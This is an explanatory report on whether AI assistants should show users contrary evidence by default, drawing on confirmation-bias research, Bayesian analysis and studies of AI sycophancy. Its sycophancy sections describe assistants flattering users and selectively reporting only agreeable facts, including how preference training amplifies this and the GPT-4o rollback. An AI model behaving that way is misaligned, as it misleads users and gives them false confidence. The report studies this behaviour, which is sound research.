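# Should AI assistants show users evidence against their hypotheses by default?

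## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude already have a view on the matter they ask about. A patient may suspect a particular illness, or a scientist may want help defending a conjecture. The assistant can give only the help they ask for, or it can also bring up evidence against their view unasked. The companies that build assistants have to choose a default for users who don't state a preference. The right default depends on how people respond to contrary evidence and how much say they should have over their own thinking.

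Take a user who has come to believe that a certain supplement improves memory, and who asks an assistant for studies that show it. Suppose that researchers have run ten small trials of the supplement, and that three found an improvement and seven found none. (The supplement and the trials are invented.) The assistant could respond in at least five ways:

1. Confirming: it describes the three favourable trials and stops there.
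2. Answer plus caveat: it describes the three favourable trials, as the user asked, and adds a sentence saying that most trials found no effect.
3. Representative: it summarizes all ten, so that the user sees the split of three to seven.
4. Challenge-first: it opens with the strongest of the seven trials that found nothing, and only then turns to the favourable ones.
5. Question-asking: it asks the user what result would change their mind, before it offers any studies or instead of offering them.

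"Surfacing disconfirming evidence" could mean anything on this list except the confirming response. The four behaviours differ considerably, which matters when reading the research. If studies found that people resent challenge-first answers, a designer would still know little about how people react to a one-sentence caveat.

In this report, a hypothesis is any claim that a user holds or suspects and brings to the assistant, whether it concerns chemistry or their own marriage. The default is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the company deploying it has asked for anything else. It doesn't apply, for example, when a user writes, "only the positive results, please, I have to argue one side of a debate."

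Disconfirming evidence is evidence that people are more likely to find if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) expresses this idea as a ratio, $p(D \mid H) / p(D \mid \text{not-}H)$, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. If a small trial of a supplement would miss a real improvement 40% of the time, and would find nothing 80% of the time if the supplement were useless, then a trial that finds nothing has a ratio of one half and is disconfirming. A friend who felt sharper after a month on the pills might well have felt sharper on sugar pills too, so that report has a ratio close to 1 and is very weak evidence. Disconfirming evidence can also turn up when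 the hypothesis is true. In this example, 40% of trials would find nothing even if the supplement worked, so an assistant that mentions such a trial is not telling the user that they are wrong.

Evidence is representative when someone has chosen it without regard to which side it favours, so that its balance matches that of the full record. This differs from giving both sides equal room. If three trials support a hypothesis and seven count against it, showing one of each looks fair but wrongly suggests that the evidence is evenly split.

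### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Nickerson distinguishes it from the work of a defence lawyer, who deliberately gathers one side of the evidence. People with confirmation bias usually do the same thing unwittingly. A request for studies showing that a supplement works fits either description. The user may be writing an advertisement, or may believe that this is how to find out whether the supplement works, and the assistant often cannot tell which from the request alone. The bias can affect how people search, what they notice and how they judge what they find, and an assistant would have to deal with each of these differently.

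The best-known experiment on search is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter presents three numbers, 2-4-6, and participants try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets and hearing whether each one fits. People tend to guess "successive even numbers" and then try 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and so on. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", every one of these triplets fits, and they can go on forever without learning that their guess is wrong. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis by looking at cases where it predicts a yes. People do this even with rules they have no stake in, so it need not come from a wish to be right. It can also be hard to identify. Nickerson relays an early objection by N. E. Wetherick that someone who proposes 3-5-7 may be supporting "numbers increasing by two" or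 trying to rule out "even numbers", and that an observer can't tell which from the triplet alone. Still, asking an assistant for studies that show an effect is very much like proposing 8-10-12, because both look for cases that fit the hypothesis.

A separate problem is attention, since people can have the right evidence and consider it against only one hypothesis. The supplement user reads about a favourable trial and correctly thinks that they would expect this result if the supplement worked. They don't ask how often a useless pill would produce the same result (one time in five, on the numbers above), which is the bottom half of the ratio. Some researchers whom Nickerson cites think this lapse accounts for much of what is called confirmation bias. In one study in the review, people could give reasons against their own view when an experimenter explicitly asked for them, but didn't do so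 unprompted, which is encouraging for the question-asking response. However, some participants in the psychologist Deanna Kuhn's research could not say what evidence would be inconsistent with their theories, so an assistant that asks such people what would change their minds may get no useful answer.

Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge the same evidence as stronger when it supports one's view. In the classic study, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to 24 undergraduates who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1.

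The students first read a short card giving only the unwelcome study's result, and both groups reported moving somewhat towards the evidence. Opponents who had just read that the death penalty deters murder shifted 0.4 points towards it. After reading the details of the method, the criticisms and the replies to them, the same opponents reported a shift of 0.9 points away. The details gave them grounds for resisting the result. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, later found much the same process in two experiments, in which people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and rated them weaker. This is a problem for an assistant, because a careful account of a contrary trial, including its limitations, also gives the user material for rejecting it.

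Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart, but this has much less support than their finding of lopsided ratings. The students reported their own changes of mind, and all of them saw the mixed pair of studies, so they can't be compared with people who saw one study or none. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and then took a position. They found that moves to an extreme did happen, but infrequently.

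An assistant can influence the search for evidence, because it does the searching, and it can perhaps redirect the user's attention. It has much less influence over the user's judgement, which happens after the answer arrives. The confirming response would harm even a user with none of these habits, because a flawless reasoner who sees only the three favourable trials, and does not know how the assistant picked them, will also draw too strong a conclusion.

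### Sycophancy

AI assistants have a bias of their own, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant should agree when the user is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the context called for correction or qualification. It sorts answers into seven types on a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Asking a clarifying question scores 2, on the challenging side of neutral, and leaving out a relevant concern scores 4, on the agreeable side.

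Whether the confirming response is sycophantic depends on the definition. Everything in it is true, since the three trials exist and found what the assistant reports. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief, so by its definition we can't tell whether the response is sycophantic until we know whether the supplement works. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does not require a factual error. It asks whether the user gave a cue, whether the answer moved towards it, and whether the answer became a worse guide to the truth, for instance by omitting relevant alternatives. An answer that accurately reports only three studies out of ten can be sycophantic by this definition. The broader definition suits the present question better, because the problem with the confirming response is what it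 omits. There is also some evidence that omission matters more than flattery. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes experiments in which one-sided facts did more than validation to make political attitudes more extreme.

Training is part of the reason a company might end up with an assistant like this. A base model first learns to continue text from a huge amount of writing. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people like hearing that they are right, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that tell them so.

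They do like it, somewhat. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had a model label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features and then tried to predict from the labels which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature moved the odds of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness helped an answer too. They also tested a reward model behind Claude 2, an early assistant from the company Anthropic, on common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. Against a correction that explained the error the flattering answer usually lost, but on the hardest misconceptions it still won 45% of the time. (These are close to worst cases, since the researchers had picked the flattering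 answers as the best of 4,096 drafts.)

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the assistant. Shapira and colleagues start from the standard result that ideal training of this kind multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimizes, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement with the user therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time. In the usual model of such comparisons, this means a reward gap of about 0.25. With $\beta = 4$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e$, roughly 2.7, so an assistant that used to agree half the time now agrees 73% of the time. With $\beta = 8$, it agrees 88% of the time. In tests with publicly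 available reward models, agreeing answers scored higher on average for some 30 to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. For prompts where the corrections scored higher, more optimization made the assistant less sycophantic.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the updated model "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users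 who tried it before the release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. This is a company's early diagnosis of its own product, and several changes were made at once, so it does not establish how much the ratings contributed. The case does show that users can like an assistant in testing even though its maker withdraws it within days of release.

Approval is unlikely to be the whole cause, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models and found it mostly in place before preference training began. Preference training, the last stage, raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, though, and much of their fine-tuning data was written by other models that had gone through preference training, so human approval may have influenced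 them indirectly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reconcile some of the conflicting findings by separating two behaviours. They found that models drop correct answers when the user objects mainly after the later stages of training, but that every base model they tested already leaned towards claims the user had put into the question.

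The supplement user states the belief in the request itself. A base model is trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a one-sided question is often a one-sided answer. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why some theory is "definitely true" and gets a reply that takes the premise for granted. Du offers this as a likely mechanism and does not measure it, but it fits what Yao and colleagues found. If this is right, ending training on approval would not be enough to make an assistant reliably mention the other seven trials, and someone would also have to decide that it should.

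### The two values in tension

One consideration in that decision is epistemic safety, which means protecting users' ability to form accurate beliefs from harm by the assistant. The supplement user who gets the confirming response may well become more confident than the ten trials warrant, partly because of the evidence the assistant selected.

The other is epistemic autonomy, a person's control over their own inquiry and the beliefs they form through it. The user asked for something specific and did not ask the assistant to supervise their inquiry. They may have read the unfavourable trials last week, or may want to hear the best case before looking for its weaknesses. Du notes the view that a chatbot should serve its users' needs and not act as an adversarial fact-checker. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawal, and OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't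 capture every preference" and said that users should have more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

The five responses do not divide neatly between the two. The confirming response does exactly what the user asked, but it omits seven trials that the user might want in order to investigate well. The question-asking response leaves the thinking to the user, but it may not provide the studies they wanted.

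## How the choice of evidence changes what a user concludes

Two people who reason flawlessly can reach opposite conclusions about the same body of research if an assistant shows them different parts of it. Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical account of how a rational person should revise a belief, makes the difference easy to calculate. The calculation is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false gives it odds of 1 to 1. When they learn something relevant, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which the previous section used to measure the strength of evidence. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

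Suppose a user suspects that coffee after lunch harms people's sleep, but gives the idea no better than even odds before reading anything. Ten independent studies (also invented) have tested it, and seven found harm while three found none. Each study had a two-in-three chance of reaching the right answer, so a finding of harm is twice as likely if coffee does harm sleep as if it doesn't. Each finding of harm therefore doubles the odds that the user is right, and each finding of no harm halves them.

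| What the user sees | Odds that coffee harms sleep | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Only the seven that found harm | 128 to 1 | 99% |
| Only the three that found none | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Three of each | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A user who sees all ten studies doubles the odds seven times and halves them three times, which multiplies them by $2^7/2^3 = 16$. The confirming response leaves the user at 99% instead of 94%, which makes the chance of being wrong seem nearly eight times smaller than it is. A user who reads only the three contrary studies does much worse and rejects a claim that is probably true. A user who reads three studies from each side ends with the same odds as before.

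The order in which a user sees the studies doesn't change the result. A user who has read only the seven favourable studies has odds of 128 to 1. If the assistant then presents the other three, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or 94%, which is correct. A newcomer who sees only those three ends at 11%. Contrary evidence therefore helps users who have already seen the rest of the evidence, but misleads those who assume it is all there is. The assistant often can't tell which kind of user it has. The user may also have read all ten studies and mistake the three for new ones, in which case they would count them twice and end at 2 to 1, or 67%.

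Showing contrary evidence helps far more when the evidence as a whole goes against the user's hypothesis. In the supplement example, 60% of trials would find an improvement if the supplement worked and 20% would if it didn't, so a favourable trial triples the odds that it works and an unfavourable one halves them. An undecided user who saw only the three favourable trials should end up 96% confident that the supplement works, but only 17% confident after seeing all ten.

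Real studies are rarely this simple, because several may come from the same laboratory or share a flaw. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent then exaggerates the strength of the evidence. An assistant that aims for a representative answer has to judge how much evidence each study adds, not just count the studies.

### Tests that can fail and tests that can't

Users also influence what they see by what they ask for, as in the number task from the previous section. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology undergraduates the triplet 2-4-6 and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it. Six got it right at the first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. The six had tried eight triplets on average, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. For every triplet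 that fitted the reasons they had given so far, the six tried about 1.8 that clashed with those reasons, while the 22 tried about 0.25.

Students did not always abandon a rule after Wason told them it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the student's next triplet still fitted the rejected rule, and three students later announced the same rule again in different words. An assistant that only tells users they are mistaken may also fail to change their minds.

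Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing cases where a hypothesis predicts a "no" is a good strategy for Wason's task but a bad one for many others. Wason had designed the task so that triplets like 8-10-12 could never expose the mistake. Klayman and Ha compare it with the situation of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertisement works, every television commercial will succeed, and the manufacturer will discover the mistake only by trying something like a magazine advertisement. But if only prime-time television works, magazine advertisements will fail just as the manufacturer expects, and only more television commercials, including some in the daytime, can reveal the mistake. If humour is what works, a dull commercial or a funny magazine advertisement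 could reveal it.

Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper urged scientists to run the tests most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that these are often positive tests, particularly when the thing in question is rare. If a share $p$ of all cases have some property, and the hypothesis picks out a share of the same size, then

$$z^{+} = z^{-} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $z^{+}$ is the chance that a predicted yes turns out to be a no, and $z^{-}$ is the chance that a predicted no turns out to be a yes. Whenever $p$ is below one half, positive tests are the likelier source of a counterexample.

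For example, suppose an illness affects 100 people in a town of 10,000. A doctor identifies 100 residents as likely patients, and 40 of them have the illness. Examining someone from this group has a 60% chance of finding a counterexample to the doctor's hypothesis. Examining one of the other 9,900 residents has about a 0.6% chance of finding one of the 60 patients the doctor missed, so a counterexample is 99 times as likely to turn up in the first group.

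A user who asks about cases that fit their hypothesis is not necessarily searching badly. "What happened to people who took this supplement?" is a positive test, and the answer could support or undermine the hypothesis. "Show me studies where it worked" is worse than anything Wason's students did, because it excludes failed trials. When the students proposed 8-10-12, they would have heard a no if the triplet had broken the rule. The confirming response removes the user's chance of seeing evidence against the hypothesis, while the representative response and the caveat restore it.

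Changing how people think of the task can also help. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but stopped answering yes or no. They told participants that triplets which fitted the rule were "DAX" and that all others were "MED". Participants treated these as two rules to discover and looked for examples of each. They succeeded far more often, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. This suggests that an assistant might do well to offer users a rival hypothesis to investigate, and not only objections to their own. (Training people to think in opposites, which a later section covers, is another approach to the same task, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) used a version of it to look for confirmation bias in language models themselves.)

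### When a chatbot picks the examples

Wason's students chose their own triplets. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ask what happens when a chatbot chooses them to suit the user. They start with a mathematical argument. A user gives each possible hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$, and tells the chatbot one of them, $h^*$, choosing each with that same probability. An impartial chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and return data from the real world, and over many rounds the user would home in on whichever hypothesis predicts those data best. A sycophantic chatbot returns data $d$ of the kind that would turn up if $h^*$ were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as though the data came from the world. Averaged over everything the user might state and the chatbot might return, the user's new probability for $h$ is

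$$\sum_d \frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d\mid h')\,p(h')}\;\sum_{h^*} p(d\mid h^*)\,p(h^*) \;=\; \sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h) \;=\; p(h)$$

The fraction is the user's ordinary Bayesian update. The sum to its right is how often the chatbot returns $d$, which equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. The probabilities of all possible data add up to one, which leaves the probability the user started with, so on average the conversation has brought users no closer to the truth.

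Each user nevertheless becomes more certain. For example, suppose a group of people know that a coin lands on one side two times in three, but not which side. Half guess heads and half guess tails, and a chatbot invents flips to match each person's guess. After 30 flips, a typical person who guessed heads has seen 20 heads and 10 tails, and puts the odds that the coin favours heads at $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. A typical person who guessed tails is equally sure that it favours tails. The average belief in the group is still 50%, and nobody has learned anything about the coin. This only requires people to believe that the flips are real.

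Batista and Griffiths then ran an experiment with 557 people whom they recruited online. The rule this time was "three even numbers", and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triplets. Participants saw 2-4-6, said what they thought the rule was, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another triplet, and they answered again, for three rounds in all. Each participant got one of five versions of the chatbot:

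- Random: it used a prepared list of random even-number triplets, whatever the participant had guessed. 29.5% of participants found the rule.
- Disconfirming: it chose triplets that obeyed the rule but broke the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 for someone who had said "increases by two". 14.1% found the rule.
- Agreeable: it praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about which triplets to choose. 11.8% found the rule.
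- Confirming: it chose triplets that fitted both the rule and the guess, such as 8-10-12. 8.4% found the rule.
- Default: it ran the task with no further instructions. 5.9% found the rule.

Participants' confidence rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one, although more than nine in ten of them were wrong. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random triplets. Losing confidence was the right response for the 70% of the random-triplets group who had not found the rule, but such a large drop was not obviously good for those who had.

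This is weaker support for challenging users than it may appear. The disconfirming chatbot was not significantly better than the confirming one at helping people find the rule (a gap of 5.7 points, with $p = 0.143$). Its advantage over the default chatbot was barely significant, on a one-sided test ($p = 0.043$). The most convincing difference is between the random triplets and the default chatbot, a gap of 23.6 points with a 95% confidence interval from 13.2 to 34.0, though this was an exploratory comparison. Random triplets are the experiment's nearest equivalent to representative evidence. They also did about twice as well as the triplets chosen to disconfirm the participant's guess, although Batista and Griffiths report no test of that gap. This is probably because a random triplet such as 40-6-18 rules out several narrow guesses at once, while a targeted one can leave similar guesses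 open. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "even numbers at equal intervals", which the participant can adopt next.

Random triplets also drove the most people away. Of the participants who saw them, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. Even if everyone who left had failed to find the rule, roughly a quarter of the whole group would have succeeded, still the best result of the five groups. But a company would care about those departures, and so should anyone who wants users to see the evidence.

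The agreeable chatbot's explicit flattery did not make people any worse at finding the rule than the default chatbot did. This fits the evidence from political conversations that one-sided facts do more damage than validation.

Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the task was abstract and carried low stakes. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on it, and probably few cared deeply about "increases by two". Unlike in Wason's task, participants could not propose triplets, and every triplet they saw obeyed the rule. This limits what we can learn from it about asking an assistant questions. In Klayman and Ha's example, which also uses "three even numbers", a person who believes "increases by two" can learn something by trying 1-3-5 and hearing a no. Batista and Griffiths's participants could never get a no, so a participant who guessed "any three numbers" saw nothing to contradict it from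 any of the chatbots.

### Free evidence and hidden selection

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that appears to show there is little risk in offering people more evidence. He proved that a rational person who can make a free observation before a decision should never expect to do worse by making it. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer and traces versions of it back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

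Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the theorem with a bet on a horse. Suppose the bet wins or loses a dollar, and a person gives the horse a 40% chance of winning. Betting would lose them 20 cents on average, so they decline. A tipster then offers a free forecast. The person thinks there is a 40% chance that the tipster will predict a win, which would raise their estimate to 70%, and a 60% chance that the tipster will predict a loss, which would lower it to 20%. If they listen, they will bet only after a favourable forecast, when the average gain is 40 cents. They therefore expect listening to gain them 16 cents on average. A tip too weak to change their decision would be worth nothing to them, but no tip could have a negative expected value, since they would act on it only if doing so looked better than their original plan.

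In general, let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $E_k$ the possible results of the observation, and $u_{ij}$ the value of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

A person who learns the result before acting can pick the best act for each result, so they can expect to do at least as well as if they had to pick one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow stress that this guarantee is only about expectations, from the person's own point of view beforehand, so a tip may still turn out to be wrong.

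An unrequested study from an assistant resembles a free tip, so the theorem seems to be a good argument for showing contrary evidence by default. But the theorem assumes that using the evidence takes no time or money, and ten study summaries take a while to read. A more serious condition is that the user must know $P(E_k\mid H_i)$, how likely they were to see this result under each hypothesis. When an assistant chooses what to show, the user learns both that a study exists and that the assistant picked it. How strongly this supports or undermines a hypothesis depends on how the assistant picks.

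Suppose the tipster praises every horse. A person who knows this ignores the praise and keeps their money, but one who takes it at face value raises their estimate from 40% to 70%, bets, and loses 20 cents on average, even though the evidence was free. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that Good's theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value. Such people need not be careless. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) shows that someone who weighs all the evidence they are shown, but doesn't consider how advocates selected it, can be a perfect Bayesian working from a wrong model. To correct the model, they would have to include the probability that an advocate would disclose or withhold each item.

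In the coffee example, an assistant that searches all ten studies for one that found harm would succeed 98% of the time even if coffee were harmless, because each study has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A user who knows the assistant did this should multiply their odds that coffee is harmful by about 1.02 on reading the result, but one who thinks the study was picked at random will double them. Similarly, if a challenge-first assistant always leads with a contrary study, finding one is almost no evidence against the user's hypothesis, and a user who doesn't know about the policy will lose more confidence than they should. A user who knows that ten studies exist, and that the assistant has shown every favourable one, can infer from the seven on the screen that the other three went the other way, and so reach 94% confidence without reading them.

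Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, studies inquiries that a person knows in advance will raise their confidence. In one example, someone who is 99% sure that a wall is red goes to look at it, knowing that it would look red even if it were white under a red light. If they treat its appearance as proof, their confidence will rise to 100% whether the wall is red or white. Das uses such cases in a broader argument about what counts as evidence, but asking for support from an assistant that looks for confirming evidence is similar, because the user will get some whether or not their hypothesis is true.

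The errors from selected evidence can add up over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If the user voices a false claim, an impartial chatbot will report a supporting fact 40% of the time. A chatbot that never lies but prefers to agree can find at least one supporting fact 64% of the time ($1 - 0.6^2$). Most of the facts shown to someone who kept voicing the false claim would therefore support it, even though every fact was true. More simulated users became 99% sure of something false than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot selected facts this way in only a tenth of its replies.

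Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and reasoned perfectly about it. These users reached false conclusions much less often, but once the chatbot favoured agreement in a fifth of its replies, they still did so more often than with an impartial one. They were more easily misled by selected truths than by fabrications, perhaps because selection is harder to detect. These results are consistent with Good's, because he compared looking at evidence with not looking, whereas Chandra and colleagues compared a selective chatbot with an impartial one. Their exact rates depend on settings they chose fairly arbitrarily, and real users are not ideal reasoners.

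Experiments with people suggest that telling them how evidence was selected helps more than telling them only that some is missing. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, had students guess whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. A computer drew five balls in each of ten rounds and showed the student every red one, but only about one in ten of the blue ones. Students who knew this rule guessed 60% in 31.3% of cases, close to the true frequency of a third. Students who knew only that they weren't seeing every draw guessed it in 53.1% of cases, little better than the 56.6% among students who had no warning. The three groups were equally confident.

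However, people who know how evidence was selected don't always correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, had people estimate the average of six numbers after a computer had shown them mainly numbers that agreed with their first guess. All of them had passed a test on how the computer chose the numbers, but many averaged only those on the screen. People neglected the missing numbers more when the calculation was more complicated, which may be why the students with the simple urn did better. Reminding people to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut this neglect by about half.

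Neither experiment involved an AI assistant or a belief that participants cared deeply about. Still, they suggest that a caveat such as "some studies disagree" may have little effect, since it resembles the warning that failed in the urn experiment. An assistant could instead say "seven of the ten trials found no effect," which is barely longer and doesn't leave the user to infer how the evidence is split.

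## Asking people to argue against their own view

An assistant that shows users contrary evidence has to choose it well and explain how it chose. It could avoid both tasks by asking users to come up with the evidence themselves, as in the question-asking response. Psychologists have studied this approach, called consider-the-opposite, for decades. They tell people to think of reasons their judgment might be wrong. The assistant wouldn't need to know much about the subject, but users could raise only the objections that occur to them.

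### Why "be fair" is not enough

Two of the psychologists who ran the 1979 capital punishment study later looked for a remedy for the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) reported two experiments with a total of 150 participants. One dealt with new evidence on social issues, which people tend to rate by whether they like the result. The other dealt with impressions of someone's personality, which people tend to test by looking for signs that confirm them.

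*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes two experiments in which some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite. Those judging a study were asked to imagine that the same study had come out the other way, and to say whether they would still have rated it as they did. Other participants got materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice, and others were told only to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did.

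Lord and colleagues argue that the bias comes from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses an unwelcome study because it compared too few states may sincerely think the objection is fair, so telling them to be fair gives them no reason to look again. Asking whether they would have minded the number of states if the result had gone the other way gives them something specific to check. A wish to please the experimenters probably doesn't explain why this kind of question works better, because an instruction to "be unbiased" makes it more obvious what the experimenters are hoping for.

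Paying people to be accurate has a similar weakness. Axt and To concluded that money helps when people know what to do but don't bother, and does little when they don't know how to do better or are already trying. In the experiments in *Reducing the causal illusion*, payment did not stop people from overestimating how well a treatment worked. Participants who gave the treatment nearly every time rarely saw what happened without it, so even if they wanted to be right, they had little to compare their results with.

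### How it might work

Arguing against one's own view may work by making contrary facts easier to recall. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this on anchoring, the tendency for estimates to drift towards a number people have just heard. The number brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then dominate the estimate. When experts in a real-world setting were asked to list arguments against the number, it influenced their estimates less.

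Axt and To describe two further explanations. Thinking about the opposite may make people less certain, so they choose an answer nearer the middle of the scale. Or they may split the difference between their first answer and the opposing one, which can work well for estimates. In one experiment in the review, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as someone who disagreed with them would. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the first guess. It was also more accurate than the average of the first guess and the one they imagined someone who agreed with them would make.

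It matters which explanation is right, because only the first requires people to think of anything true. Suppose the user from the previous section, who has read all ten coffee studies and is rightly 94% sure that coffee after lunch harms sleep, averages their estimate with that of an imagined sceptic who puts it at 20%. They end up at 57%, and a psychologist who counted any drop in confidence as a reduction in bias would record this as a success. Moving towards the middle helps people who are overconfident, and many experiments deliberately choose questions on which most people are, but an assistant can't select for overconfident users.

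In another experiment in the review, people looked at data that showed no link between certain personality traits and success as a firefighter. Those who then had to explain two possible relationships judged the data more accurately than those who explained only one. A follow-up suggested that explaining an alternative helps only if people find it plausible.

### Thinking in opposites

The most impressive results come from the original version of Wason's number task, in which the rule is "increasing numbers". In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) gave half of their 120 volunteers a short lesson before the task. The lesson used a row of shapes instead of numbers. The experimenter listed properties the shapes shared, such as straight sides, and suggested testing each property by proposing its opposite. If a row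 of shapes with curved sides also fits the rule, straight sides don't matter, and the learner can move on to the next property.

Someone who applies this to 2-4-6 may notice that the numbers are even and try 3-5-7, which also fits. They may then notice that the numbers go up and try 6-4-2, which doesn't fit, so they learn that the direction matters. Of the 60 people who had the lesson, 47 found the rule within the three guesses allowed, compared with 22 of the 60 who had no lesson. Twenty-seven people with the lesson were right on their first guess, compared with three without it. Of those who had the lesson, 95% tried a descending triplet at some point, compared with 60% of the others.

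The lesson might have worked just by making people look closely at the numbers. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) therefore included a group who listed the properties of 2-4-6 and built new triplets from them, but did not look for opposites. Only 23 of these 60 people found the rule, about as many as with no lesson. The people who thought in opposites tried fewer triplets before each guess than those with no lesson, but their triplets tested a wider range of properties.

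The two papers may not confirm the result independently, because they may share some participants. Both report that 47 of 60 people succeeded with the lesson and 22 of 60 without it, and both cite the same ethics approval. The effect is still large for this kind of research.

The lesson also suits the task unusually well because the property people overlook has an obvious opposite, which many hypotheses lack. The opposite of "this supplement improves memory" is presumably "this supplement harms memory", but the serious rival is that it does nothing. The choice of contrast can matter a lot even in the number task. In experiments by Gale and Ball that Branchini and colleagues review, people did the DAX and MED version of the task and saw an example of each rule. The first example was 2-4-6. About 75% succeeded when the second was 6-4-2, about 34% when it was 9-8-1, and about 20% when it was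 4-4-4.

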